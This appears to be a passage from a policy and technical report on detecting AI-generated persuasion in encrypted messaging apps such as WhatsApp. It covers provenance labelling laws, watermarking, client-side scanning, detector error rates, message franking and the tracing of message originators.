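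India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Companies that offer AI tools must label synthetic audio, images and video and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent identifier. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answer and display a label. The government's explanatory note to the 2025 draft limited this platform duty to public content, so it would cover WhatsApp channels but not family groups. WhatsApp tells channel administrators in some countries that the law requires them to use its new label, but it has not said which countries.

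California's SB 942 requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden mark in their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. AB 853 moved the starting date to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to show users the available provenance data and prohibits them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible. The definition of these platforms includes "mass messaging" platforms with more than two million monthly users. WhatsApp is large enough, but a court could decide that the phrase covers broadcast features such as channels and not private chats. If the law does cover private chats, WhatsApp could comply by reading and displaying provenance data on the phone, which would not weaken its encryption.

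### Why plain text mostly escapes

A text message contains only characters, so if someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into WhatsApp, no signed record of its origin goes with it. The remaining option is a watermark in the choice of words, but short messages offer too few choices to detect one reliably.

In a simple scheme, the AI system secretly divides the possible next words into two halves each time it writes a word, and slightly favours one half. Ordinary writing uses favoured words about 50 percent of the time. Suppose the watermarked text uses them 60 percent of the time. For a message of n words, the distance from ordinary writing in standard deviations is:

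z = (0.6n − 0.5n) ÷ √(0.25n) = 0.2√n

A 55-word reply, about as long as those the elite debaters wrote, scores 1.5 on average, and about one in 14 ordinary messages would score at least that high by chance. A 200-word message averages 2.8, which about one in 430 ordinary messages would reach, and a 400-word message averages 4, which about one in 30,000 would reach. With billions of messages a day, a detector would need a threshold of at least 4, and few messages are long enough to reach it. Rewording the text also weakens the signal.

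Large AI companies are starting to watermark text. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, writes that EU rules led Anthropic to do so. He objects that a simple AI mark doesn't distinguish people who use AI because of a disability or to write in a second language from people who use it to deceive. A propagandist can avoid the mark by running an open model that doesn't watermark its text.

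The law on visible labels is also narrower for text. Article 50 requires disclosure when someone publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Private messages do not count as published, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft guidelines. The Indian and Californian rules concern images, audio and video. A voter who receives an individually written AI message from a stranger will therefore usually have no mark to check.

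### What a mark can reveal about its sender

A provenance record that contains only the label "made with AI" reveals little about anyone. But a record can also include a name, device, time and place. This information travels with the file to every later recipient, including people the creator never intended to contact. The messaging company cannot read it in an encrypted message, but any recipient can pass it to the police.

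WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* illustrates this with a scenario, quoted by Masnick, about a documentary filmmaker. She enters her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in a settings panel she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers, uses no AI at all, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad with her name still in the file.

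She could have declined only if she had known the setting existed. WITNESS also warns that someone could identify a photographer by combining the times, places and devices recorded in many files, even if no single file identifies them. A government could also require creators to attach their identity before distributing anything, without any change to the C2PA standard. Citizens might notice such a law, but they would be less likely to notice an official collecting records from published files.

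*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to protect the identity of the person who signs, ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. It considers a photographer who documents human-rights abuses and wants to show which news agency they work for without revealing their name. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could then force it to. The methods protect only the signature, so the picture may still show the photographer's reflection or street.

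Checking a file can also compromise the recipient's privacy, because uploading a family picture to Gemini to look for a SynthID watermark shares the picture with Google. A detector that ran on the phone would avoid the upload, but it would also let people trying to remove the watermark test their attempts privately.

Signal removes metadata from photographs, which makes C2PA unreliable there but also prevents a recipient from learning where a protester took a photograph. A messaging app that kept complete provenance records to identify AI content would give up that protection. It could instead check the record on the sender's phone, delete it, and add a single "made with AI" flag to the encrypted message. Recipients would have to trust the sender's app, because they could no longer check the original signature, and a modified app could leave the flag out. But the flag would contain nothing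 about the sender and would be enough for an automatic label.

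## Detecting content on the user's device

A provenance signal helps only if someone added it and it is still attached when the content reaches the user. Without one, software has to examine the content itself to find out whether it is false or AI-generated. Client-side detection does this on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. The message stays encrypted in transit, but the chat stays private only if the detection results stay on the device.

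Such software can compare a file with a list of known items, or it can use a trained classifier to judge files that nobody has examined before. It can then warn only the user or report the result to someone else, such as the company or the police. Examples exist for all four combinations:

| | Warns only the user | Reports to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Matches known items | A 2020 proposal for fact-checked images | Apple's 2021 plan for photos |
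| Classifies new items | Google's scam detection | Searches for grooming on some unencrypted services |

The grooming searches run on companies' servers, because those companies can read the messages. The other three run on the phone.

### Matching known images

*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo et al., 2020) proposes a way for WhatsApp to warn people about images that fact-checkers have already found to be false. WhatsApp would keep a list of perceptual hashes of these images and send it to every phone, with regular updates. When someone sends a picture, the app would hash it before encryption and check the hash against the list. The recipient's phone would repeat the check after decryption. If either phone found a match, the app could show a warning that names the fact-check or stop the picture from going any further.

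The researchers matched images with PDQ, which produces the 256-digit hashes that tiplines also use. PDQ shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 grey squares and represents it as a mixture of 256 coarse patterns of light and dark. It assigns a one to each pattern stronger than the median and a zero to the rest. Compression mostly alters fine detail, so it changes few of the digits.

If the digits of two unrelated pictures were independent, 128 of them would differ on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A limit of about 31 differences would be 12 standard deviations below that average, so unrelated photographs should almost never match by accident. Errors are more likely between pictures that look alike, such as two newspaper clippings with the same layout and different headlines.

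The list of hashes would easily fit on a phone. *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020) draws on about 120,000 images from Brazilian and Indian fact-checking websites, and at 32 bytes each, their hashes would take less than 4 megabytes. Reis and colleagues suggest shrinking the list further with a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set. However, a standard Bloom filter finds only exact matches, so it would miss copies whose hashes differ by even one digit.

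A match shows that the picture is the same as one in a fact-check, but not that anyone is misusing it. A genuine picture of a 2013 flood would trigger the same warning in a conversation about that flood as in a post that falsely presents it as last week's flood. The warning should therefore describe the false claim that fact-checkers examined instead of calling the picture false.

### How many shares a warning could reach

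Reis and colleagues looked for fact-checked images in public political groups around Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election, and compared the date of each share with the date of the first fact-check:

| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| False images found | 135 | 205 |
| Times people shared them | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares after the fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |
| All image shares in the collection | 34,109 | about 810,000 |

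One picture accounts for more than a third of the Indian shares. Without it, 71.7 percent came after the fact-check.

These percentages are upper limits on what matching could have prevented. In Brazil, a warning would have come too late for 59 percent of the shares of these images, and some people would have ignored a warning that arrived in time. The figures also do not cover false images that no fact-checker had examined.

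A rough calculation suggests that this last group was by far the largest in India. The 205 images made up only 0.36 percent of image shares in the collection, while Garimella and Eckles estimated that misinformation made up about 13 percent in a similar Indian collection. Fact-checked images would then account for about 3 percent of misinformation shares. Warnings that began on the day of the fact-check could have reached:

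0.36 ÷ 13 × 0.82 ≈ 2 percent of misinformation shares

A well-run system should do better than this. Fact-checkers often publish only an altered version of an image, so the researchers could not match every image that had been checked. *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* also used manual labelling by experts, and contains 897 Indian images instead of 205. WhatsApp could also obtain original files from tiplines. But even a list that included ten times as many shares would cover less than a quarter of the misinformation.

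Matching works for an AI-made image that many people forward unchanged, once a fact-checker has seen it. A campaign with an image generator can make each match useful for less time by replacing its pictures often. If fact-checkers took nearly three days to check each image, as they did on average for text claims in India in 2021, a campaign that released a new picture every two days would usually replace each one before it was added to the list.

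Matching misses almost all individually written variants, because each has no second copy to match. Embeddings like those that tiplines use could help a phone recognise new wordings of a fact-checked claim, but not the new arguments that a chatbot can produce in every reply.

### Matching without revealing the list or the picture

Organisations that fight child sexual abuse keep their hash lists secret, partly because offenders could use them to find out which files are known. Attackers might also partly reconstruct a picture from its hash, a risk that several respondents raised with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, according to its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). A company therefore can't simply put such a list on every phone. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presents protocols that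 let a phone and a server compare hashes privately.

A simpler protocol than theirs shows how this is possible. Let h be the picture's hash, a the phone's secret number and b the server's. The phone sends h^a, and the server returns (h^a)^b. The phone then uses a to undo its own exponentiation, which leaves h^b. The server has also sent every hash on its list, each raised to the power b, and the picture is on the list if h^b is among them.

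Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. With h = 3, a = 5, b = 7 and a divisor of 23, the phone sends 13, the server returns 9, and the phone converts that to 2. The list entry for the same picture is 3^7 = 2,187, which also leaves a remainder of 2. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so neither side can work out the other's hashes.

Here only the phone receives the result, whereas in Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocols the server can receive it instead. IETF's *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end to end encrypted communications* explains that the result shows whether the phone's hash is on the list or, in the approximate version, close to one that is.

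Close matches are much harder to find privately, because changing one digit of h produces an entirely different h^b. The approximate protocol took about 27 seconds to check one picture against a million others, and it missed almost 17 percent of slightly altered images. Newer phones and protocols should be faster, but billions of people send pictures through these apps.

Private matching also prevents users from finding out what is on the list. Kulshrestha and Mayer warned in the Washington Post in August 2021 that a government could use a system like theirs against political speech, and concluded that the technology was dangerous.

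A messaging app that only warns users about debunked images can avoid this problem, because fact-checks are already public. The app can store the whole list on the phone and link each hash to the article that debunks the image. Anyone can then check whether the list also includes images that don't belong there, such as a protest leaflet. Because a public list is simpler and safer for this purpose, the most advanced cryptography in this field is of little use against persuasion.

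### Classifiers that run on the phone

A classifier can assess a file that isn't on any list. Its developers train it on many examples, such as real and AI-generated photographs, to give each new file a score. The app flags a file if its score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI images but also flags more genuine ones.

Google Messages has had on-device scam detection for conversations since 2025. A small AI model checks chats with people who are not in the user's contacts for patterns typical of fraud. If it finds any, the phone shows a warning, and the user can dismiss it or block and report the sender. Google receives messages only if the user reports them. Users can turn the feature off, and a similar one for phone calls is off by default.

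Apple's Communication Safety checks on the device for nudity in pictures that children send or receive. A reader quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) points out that this differs from scanning to catch adults who share abuse material. Communication Safety can work by showing a warning on the phone, but catching those adults requires alerting someone else.

Scam detection is the closest existing model for detecting conversational persuasion, because it follows a whole exchange instead of checking one file. It could be adapted to warn users that a friendly stranger may be a bot. But scammers eventually ask for money or a password, which a political bot never has to do. Its messages may contain only arguments that a neighbour might also make, so a classifier would have to rely on signs of AI writing, which also appear when honest people use AI to write their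 messages.

### Sealed hardware on a server

A phone can't run the largest AI models. WhatsApp's Private Processing, announced in 2025, instead sends selected messages to sealed hardware in a data centre. WhatsApp uses it for optional features such as summaries of unread messages, not to detect persuasion, but a user could in principle send a suspicious video to a detector the same way.

Before sending anything, the phone requests a signed statement identifying the software running on the hardware and checks it against a public record. The phone then encrypts its request so that only that software can read it. Another company relays the request so that Meta doesn't see the user's IP address. The hardware processes the message in protected memory, returns an encrypted answer and keeps no copy.

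This protects messages much better than an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can read what users send. But the message still leaves the phone, and the user has to trust the chip makers as well as WhatsApp. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from several widely used kinds of protected hardware. Meta runs the data centres, so it is well placed to carry out such an attack or prevent one.

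### Detectors on real-world files

Detectors often do well on the kinds of files their developers trained them on and much worse on what people share. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate fakes from genuine files, leading open-source detectors scored 45 percent lower for images, 48 percent lower for audio and 50 percent lower for video than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

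Messaging apps also make detection harder by compressing files, which can remove the faint traces that detectors look for. For this reason, Dell'Anna and colleagues included copies shared through three social networks in *TrueFake* (2025), a collection of 600,000 images. WhatsApp compresses photographs too, so a detector's score on original files is weak evidence of how well it will work on images shared in a family group chat.

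Newer generators make this worse. The filter in the Uttar Pradesh study, for example, caught only 49 percent of test images from FLUX.1.

Detection works surprisingly well on text, which isn't affected by compression. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. An open-source detector did much worse. However, such tests use polished passages, which are very different from a WhatsApp message that mixes Hindi and English. Pangram also runs on servers, and a version small enough for a phone might be less accurate.

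Someone who knows how a detector works can often alter a file so that the detector misses it.

### What a 1 percent error rate does

Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Consider one with 95 percent sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95 percent of its targets, and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags one in a hundred other images. The share of its flags that are right is:

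(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

With the Uttar Pradesh estimates of prevalence, 10,000 images would produce the following flags:

| Target | Targets among 10,000 images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-generated image | 110 | 104.5 | 98.9 | 51% |
| Political AI-generated images | 4 | 3.8 | 100 | 3.7% |

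The second row assumes a detector that specifically recognises political AI images. A general AI detector would also flag all the AI-made greetings, so fewer than 2 percent of its 203 flags would be for political AI images. For 90 percent of the political detector's flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one image in 24,000.

WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, according to figures that Reis and colleagues cite. At that volume, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 45 million images a day. Human review would expose these private images to strangers, and at ten seconds per image, WhatsApp would need more than 15,000 reviewers working eight-hour days for the false alarms alone.

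Lower sensitivity makes the flags even less reliable. If the detector caught only 49 percent of AI images, about 35 percent of its flags would be correct, down from 51 percent. But AI images have probably become more common since 2024. If they made up 10 percent of all images, 91 percent of the original detector's flags would be correct.

A detector is much more useful when someone runs it on a single suspicious file. At the same error rates, 99 percent of the flags will be correct if half of the pictures users choose to check are AI-generated. Checking only these pictures also avoids scanning anyone's others, though it helps only people who already have doubts.

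A correct flag still doesn't mean that the sender is trying to deceive anyone. Two-thirds of the AI images in Uttar Pradesh were greetings and religious pictures. A candidate may clone her own voice to address voters in a language she doesn't speak. An AI detector would also miss old photographs with false captions, which were a far more common kind of misinformation in India's public groups in 2019. An app that treats "made with AI" as a synonym for "misleading" will therefore make many mistakes even with a perfect detector.

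### Apple's plan and the argument over scanning

The argument over client-side detection has mostly been about child sexual abuse material. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service, against a list of hashes of known abuse images. The plan did not cover messages. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the result to each photo, but the result could not be read on the phone. Apple could decrypt the records for matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches. Employees would then review the photos and report confirmed cases to an American child-protection centre.

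The threshold of 30 matches was meant to protect people from being reported over accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, someone with 10,000 photos would have 0.01 false matches on average, and reaching 30 would be practically impossible. The threshold would not work for a political deepfake, which a million people may each forward once. Almost none of them would reach 30 matches, and lowering the threshold to one would remove the protection against accidental matches.

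Security researchers objected strongly, and some soon produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

The best-known case against such systems is *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by 14 cryptographers and security researchers, including Ronald Rivest, Whitfield Diffie and Ross Anderson. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises their argument as being that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The software checks everyone, unlike a wiretap aimed at a suspect. It can't distinguish the hash of an abuse image from that of a political cartoon, so only policy limits what it looks for, and governments can change policy. The software also gives attackers another way into the phone.

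Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, replied in 2022 that designers can reduce these risks. For example, several independent child-protection organisations could each confirm that a hash belongs on the list. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer later developed cryptographic proofs that would let outsiders verify such approvals without seeing the images.

Other defenders stress the benefits and precision of matching. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, says that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. DIGIT reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute make a similar argument for private matching. Europol's director warned in March 2026 that investigations would suffer if companies lost the legal basis for voluntary detection, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp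 slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

The defenders' case depends on the target being identifiable by experts and illegal whoever sends it. Most political persuasion is legal, and people disagree about which messages are misleading. A government that helps choose which messages to detect may be choosing which criticism of itself to suppress. Having several organisations approve the list would help less here, because they could not settle what counts as unacceptable persuasion in the way that they can identify an image of abuse. Someone could therefore reasonably support scanning for abuse images but oppose scanning for propaganda. ISD's *Online Safety Regulation & Private Online Communications* (2025) likewise treats the debate about abuse material as often specific to that harm.

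### The law in December 2026

No EU or UK law requires a messaging service to scan encrypted chats for AI-generated persuasion. The disputed laws on scanning concern child sexual abuse and, in the UK, terrorism.

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, but a temporary exception allows companies to search them voluntarily for child sexual abuse. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that EU countries adopted a new one in July, which lasts until 3 April 2028. The text in European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a message just before the phone encrypts it.

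The same text's only stated objective is to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse, so a company could not use the exception to justify reporting political deepfakes. Companies that use the exception must publish their false-positive rates, and a person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it.

Negotiations on permanent rules were still open in early December, with the next session due on 8 December. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content. But in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which holds the rotating presidency of the EU Council, proposes dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warns that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Parliament wants searches limited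 to particular users and approved by a judge (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's account (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

The United Kingdom has a stronger power that it had not used by early 2026. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a company to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content, even in private messages. It can also order the company to try to develop such technology. For terrorism, an order to use approved technology can cover only public content. Ofcom can approve only technology that meets accuracy standards that a government minister has approved and published. Ofcom sent its advice on those standards in May 2026.

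By February 2026, ministers had not approved any standards and Ofcom had issued no orders (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*). A letter in June still listed the standards among Ofcom's remaining tasks (Griffiths, 2026). In November, Ofcom announced stricter rules on child sexual abuse material (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026), but its codes of practice cannot recommend scanning private messages.

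Critics consider the power itself unlawful. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that an order would effectively end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the country and would violate the rights to privacy and free expression. Ofcom says it would consider the risks to encryption when deciding whether an order is necessary and proportionate. Nobody will know how it would weigh those risks until it proposes an order for an encrypted service.

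### Privacy under each design

The four privacy questions have very different answers for the different designs:

| Design | What leaves the phone? | Who learns it? | Can the user decline? | Could someone secretly search for other content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list, warning only | Nothing | Nobody but the user | Yes, if the app has a switch | Hard, because anyone can inspect the list |
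| Classifier, warning only | Nothing | Nobody but the user | Yes, if the app has a switch | Possible through an update, but users would see odd warnings |
| Secret list with reports | Matches, perhaps with the file | The company and perhaps the police | Only by leaving the service | Easy for whoever controls the list |
| Classifier with reports | Flagged files, many of them innocent | Reviewers and perhaps the police | Only by leaving the service | Easy, because a model is hard to inspect |
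| Sealed hardware | The encrypted message | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | Yes, in WhatsApp's current version | Hard, if outsiders keep checking the software |

The sender cannot choose whether the recipient's phone checks a message. This lack of choice matters little if only the recipient sees the result, but much more if the phone reports the sender.

A warning system can also restrict what users send. Reis and colleagues would allow WhatsApp to block a matched image as well as label it. Blocking could prevent a user from sending a debunked picture to a friend with the comment "this is fake", whereas a label that users can override would still let them send it.

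A system that warns users can also easily be changed to report on them. Reis and colleagues describe a system that works entirely on the phone, but they add that WhatsApp's owner could collect statistics on matches and on users who repeatedly send flagged content. A company could start doing this with only a small software update, and the user would see the same warning as before.

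## Reporting messages and tracing where they came from

Software that scans a phone can check messages nobody has complained about, whereas a report starts when someone in the chat decides to show a message to the company. The company then has to work out whether the message was really sent, and whether the account that sent it is the one to investigate.

### Why a report needs proof

WhatsApp has no readable copy of a message to check a report against, so someone with a modified app could report a message that nobody sent, perhaps to get a rival campaigner banned. Screenshots are no better as evidence. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reporting on the chat platform Discord, points out that people can forge them by copying another user's name and profile picture.

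Message franking is a cryptographic method that lets a platform verify that a reported message was really sent, without reading unreported ones. Facebook used it for its encrypted Secret Conversations in 2016, according to *Outside Looking In* (2022), a survey of moderation under encryption, which adds that some encrypted services do without it. Suppose a stranger writes to a voter that polling has moved to Thursday. Franking then works as follows:

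1. **Commitment.** The sender's phone picks a random key, k, and uses it to compute a short code, c, from the message. The code reveals nothing about the message to anyone without k, and nobody can find a different message and key that produce the same code. The phone encrypts the message and k together, and sends c alongside them.
2. **Server tag.** The server cannot read the message, but it knows which account sent it and to whom. It computes a second code, t, from c and these details, using a secret key of its own, and passes everything on. It doesn't have to keep a copy.
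3. **Check on arrival.** The voter's phone decrypts the message and k, and computes c again. If the result doesn't match, the phone discards the message.
4. **Opening on report.** If the voter reports the message, her phone sends the company the message, k, c and t. The company recomputes both codes. The first shows that this is the message the sender committed to, and the second that this account sent it.

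*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes two guarantees that a reporting system should provide: users cannot report a message that nobody sent, or send one that the recipient cannot report. Facebook's first design did not provide the second guarantee. *SoK* (2022), a survey, explains that a sender could prepare a harmful attachment and a harmless one that Facebook's servers treated as duplicates, so a report showed only the harmless one. Later protocols fix this, which matters for AI-generated content because a deepfake usually arrives as an attachment.

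Only Meta can check the server tag, because only Meta has the key. If somebody leaks a report, a newspaper can't use the tag to verify who wrote the message. *SoK* calls this deniability a fundamental goal of Facebook's design. It also means that a court would have to trust Meta to report the result of the check truthfully.

### Reporting a whole conversation

A verified message can still mislead if it is reported without its context. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for an example of a false election rumour, and it replies that people can vote by text message. If he reports only the reply, franking proves that the bot sent it, and the reply looks like an attempt to keep people from voting. Existing reporting systems often include surrounding messages, but a modified app can leave some out without the company noticing. Timestamps don't fully establish the order of a conversation, because one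 person may send a message before the other's latest one arrives.

Namavari and Ristenpart propose transcript franking, which lets a moderator check the order of reported messages and whether any are missing. In a two-person chat, the server keeps two counters for each person, one for messages sent and one for messages received. Each time a message is sent or received, the server raises the relevant counter and issues a receipt containing the message's commitment and the current counts. A report includes these receipts. If the bot's reported messages have sent counts of 4 and 7, the moderator knows that two of its messages in between are missing. The received counts show which messages each side already had when it wrote. An earlier proposal relied on the users' phones for the order of messages, so an abusive user could lie about it.

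The method also lets people report their own side of a conversation. The other phone confirms that it has received a valid message, and the server's receipt for that confirmation serves as evidence. A malicious user could block their phone from sending the confirmation. The sender's phone would detect this and could end the conversation, but the sender couldn't prove to a moderator that the confirmation was withheld.

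A user can also withhold the key to a message, so the moderator sees that the message exists but cannot read it. This would help with a problem Wang and colleagues describe, in which people must either reveal more of a private conversation or risk having their report fail for lack of evidence. Someone reporting a political chatbot could hide what she told it about her health and still show that the report has no unexplained gaps.

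A group needs two counters per member, so a WhatsApp group of the maximum size, 1,024 members, needs 2,048. Storing counters for every chat could be too expensive for a large service, so the paper also describes a version in which the phones store them. Moderators would still have to remember that members of one group may see different transcripts. *Send and Pretend* (Gegenhuber, Grefner and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious member can send different versions to different members in WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema without triggering a warning.

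### From the last sender to the first

Franking identifies whoever sent the reported copy. Suppose Asha uploads a deepfake and sends it to Bilal, who forwards it to Chitra, who forwards it to Dev. If Dev reports it, the platform identifies Chitra, who may have thought it was real. Tracing is meant to identify Asha as the original sender, and cryptographers have proposed several ways to do this without giving the platform access to unreported messages.

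Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019) introduced the idea in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*. In their scheme, the server stores a small encrypted record of every message, and the message contains the key to its own record. Each record of a forwarded message contains the key to the record before it. When Dev reports the deepfake, the company gets the key to the last record and can work backwards to Asha. A second version also traces the message forwards to find everyone else who received the deepfake through forwarding.

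To trace a message, the company must be able to link each record to a sender and a recipient. That would require something close to a general log of who messages whom, which WhatsApp says it does not keep.

Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh (2021) proposed a less intrusive alternative in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*. The first sender's identity travels with the message in a form that only the platform can read, and only after someone reports the message. The platform learns that Asha sent it first, but not who forwarded it after her. The scheme also needs less storage.

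Both schemes need only one report, but FACTS, which Liu, Roche and colleagues presented in 2022, requires many. The server counts users' complaints without learning which message they concern. When the count for a message passes a threshold, the system reveals the message and its first sender. The count is approximate because messages share parts of one large table to save space.

| Method | When the platform learns something | Whose part in the chain it learns |
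|---|---|---|
| Message franking | After one report | Chitra |
| Path traceback | After one report | Asha, Bilal and Chitra |
| Tree traceback | After one report | All of them, and everyone else who received a forwarded copy |
| Source tracking | After one report | Asha |
| FACTS | After enough complaints | Asha |

In each case the platform also learns what the message said. All of these methods trace only messages sent with the app's forward button, so if Bilal saves the video and sends it as a new message, the trail from Dev's copy ends at Bilal.

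### What a complaint threshold spares

Suppose the threshold is 100 complaints and one reader in 1,000 complains:

| Message | Readers | Expected complaints | Does the platform see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour in one family group | 50 | 0.05 | No |
| Rumour in one town | 20,000 | 20 | Almost certainly not |
| Viral deepfake | 500,000 | 500 | Yes, after about 100,000 people have read it |
| 1,000 AI-written variants | 500 each | 0.5 each | No |

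The threshold protects the family completely, since even 50 complaints would not meet it. It also protects the campaign that sends variants, although the variants together reach as many people as the deepfake.

Suppose the message in the town is a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe, and twenty of his supporters complain about it. His party needs 80 more accounts to reach the threshold of 100 complaints and expose whoever first sent the recording. At the price assumed earlier for fake accounts, one dollar each, that costs $80. Each account must have received the recording, but this is easy if it is circulating in a public group. FACTS can stop one account from complaining 100 times, but it cannot detect whether complaints come from people who were offended or people who were hired to complain.

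Raising the threshold to 10,000 would increase the cost of this attack to almost $10,000. But the viral deepfake would then need about ten million readers before the platform saw it, and a party with 10,000 active volunteers could still reach the threshold without buying any accounts. A human reviewer could decline to punish the person who sent the recording, but the company would already know who that person was.

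### India's traceability rule

India put tracing into law in February 2021. Large messaging services must be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when ordered to. If that person is abroad, the service must identify the first person in India who sent it, according to a client alert from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas (2021).

The government defended the rule by saying it recognises privacy as a fundamental right and would use tracing only for very serious offences, according to a statement reproduced in TaxGuru's *The Government Respects the Right of Privacy*. These include rape, child sexual abuse material, and committing or inciting offences against national security or public order. Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the minister responsible, said it was up to WhatsApp to find a technical solution that protected both privacy and public order, "whether through encryption or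 otherwise", according to Republic World.

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, just before it took effect. The company argued that tracing would force it to keep a fingerprint of every message, which would break end-to-end encryption. It asked the court to declare the rule unconstitutional and beyond the government's powers under India's IT Act, and to shield the company from criminal liability for not complying (Supreme Today, 2024).

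If WhatsApp stored a fingerprint of every message, such as a hash, next to the account that first sent it, officials could search everyone's messages for any text they could guess. For example, an official could hash a sentence from a protest leaflet and look up who sent it first, even if no recipient had reported it. The log would also be unreliable, because changing one character of a message produces a different hash. The Internet Society's *Fingerprint techniques to locate originator of message not absolute, vulnerable to impersonation* (2021) raises another objection, that someone could impersonate the sender.

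WhatsApp's argument goes a little too far, because source tracking would let police trace a message obtained from a recipient's phone without the company storing a hash of every message. But every user's messages would still have to carry a hidden identity, and source tracking alone cannot satisfy the clause about foreign senders. If Asha lives in Dubai, the company has to find the first person in India who passed the message on. That requires the whole chain of forwards, and possibly the whole tree, because the video may have entered India through several people. The clause therefore favours the most intrusive design, and may expose someone who only forwarded a cousin's video.

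Critics also cite foreign rulings. *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026) draws on *Podchasov v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Russia's demand that Telegram decrypt messages violated the right to privacy. The ruling does not bind Indian judges, and it concerned reading messages rather than finding their first sender. When the Delhi High Court asked in April 2024 whether any other country had considered the matter, WhatsApp's lawyer said that no other country had such a rule, "Not even in Brazil" (Udayavani, *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules*, 2024).

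The judges have left the main question in the case open for five and a half years. On 8 January 2026, the Delhi High Court sent 24 petitions, including those of WhatsApp and its parent company, to a different bench for a hearing on 16 January. WhatsApp was still fighting the rule in court on 2 December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026).

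The outcome may matter less for AI-generated persuasion than either side suggests, because most political persuasion is not a listed offence, even when it is misleading. The rule would cover a deepfake that incites a riot but not a chatbot that argues for a candidate. But "public order" is broad enough for a government to use the rule against the organisers of a protest.

### What the name of an account is worth

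The first person to send a video on WhatsApp may have had no part in making it. She may have downloaded it from TikTok, received it on Telegram or saved it from another WhatsApp chat. If ten people do this independently, there are ten first senders. One of them may have sent it to ask her family whether it was real.

AI makes the account that tracing finds even less informative. A generated recording lacks clues that a real one may contain, such as where it was filmed or whose voice it is. A campaign can have one person write the prompt, run the generator in another country and post the result through an account that someone else rented out for a few dollars. Tracing would then identify only the person who rented out the account. The company whose software made the recording may know more about its customer than WhatsApp does, unless the campaign ran an open model on its own computer.

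India's rule that an account works only while its SIM card is active would make account names somewhat more useful. Deccan Chronicle reports that WhatsApp has privately resisted the rule and that the government has given it until 31 December 2026 to comply. Even with the rule in force, a campaign could pay people to keep SIMs active in their own names.

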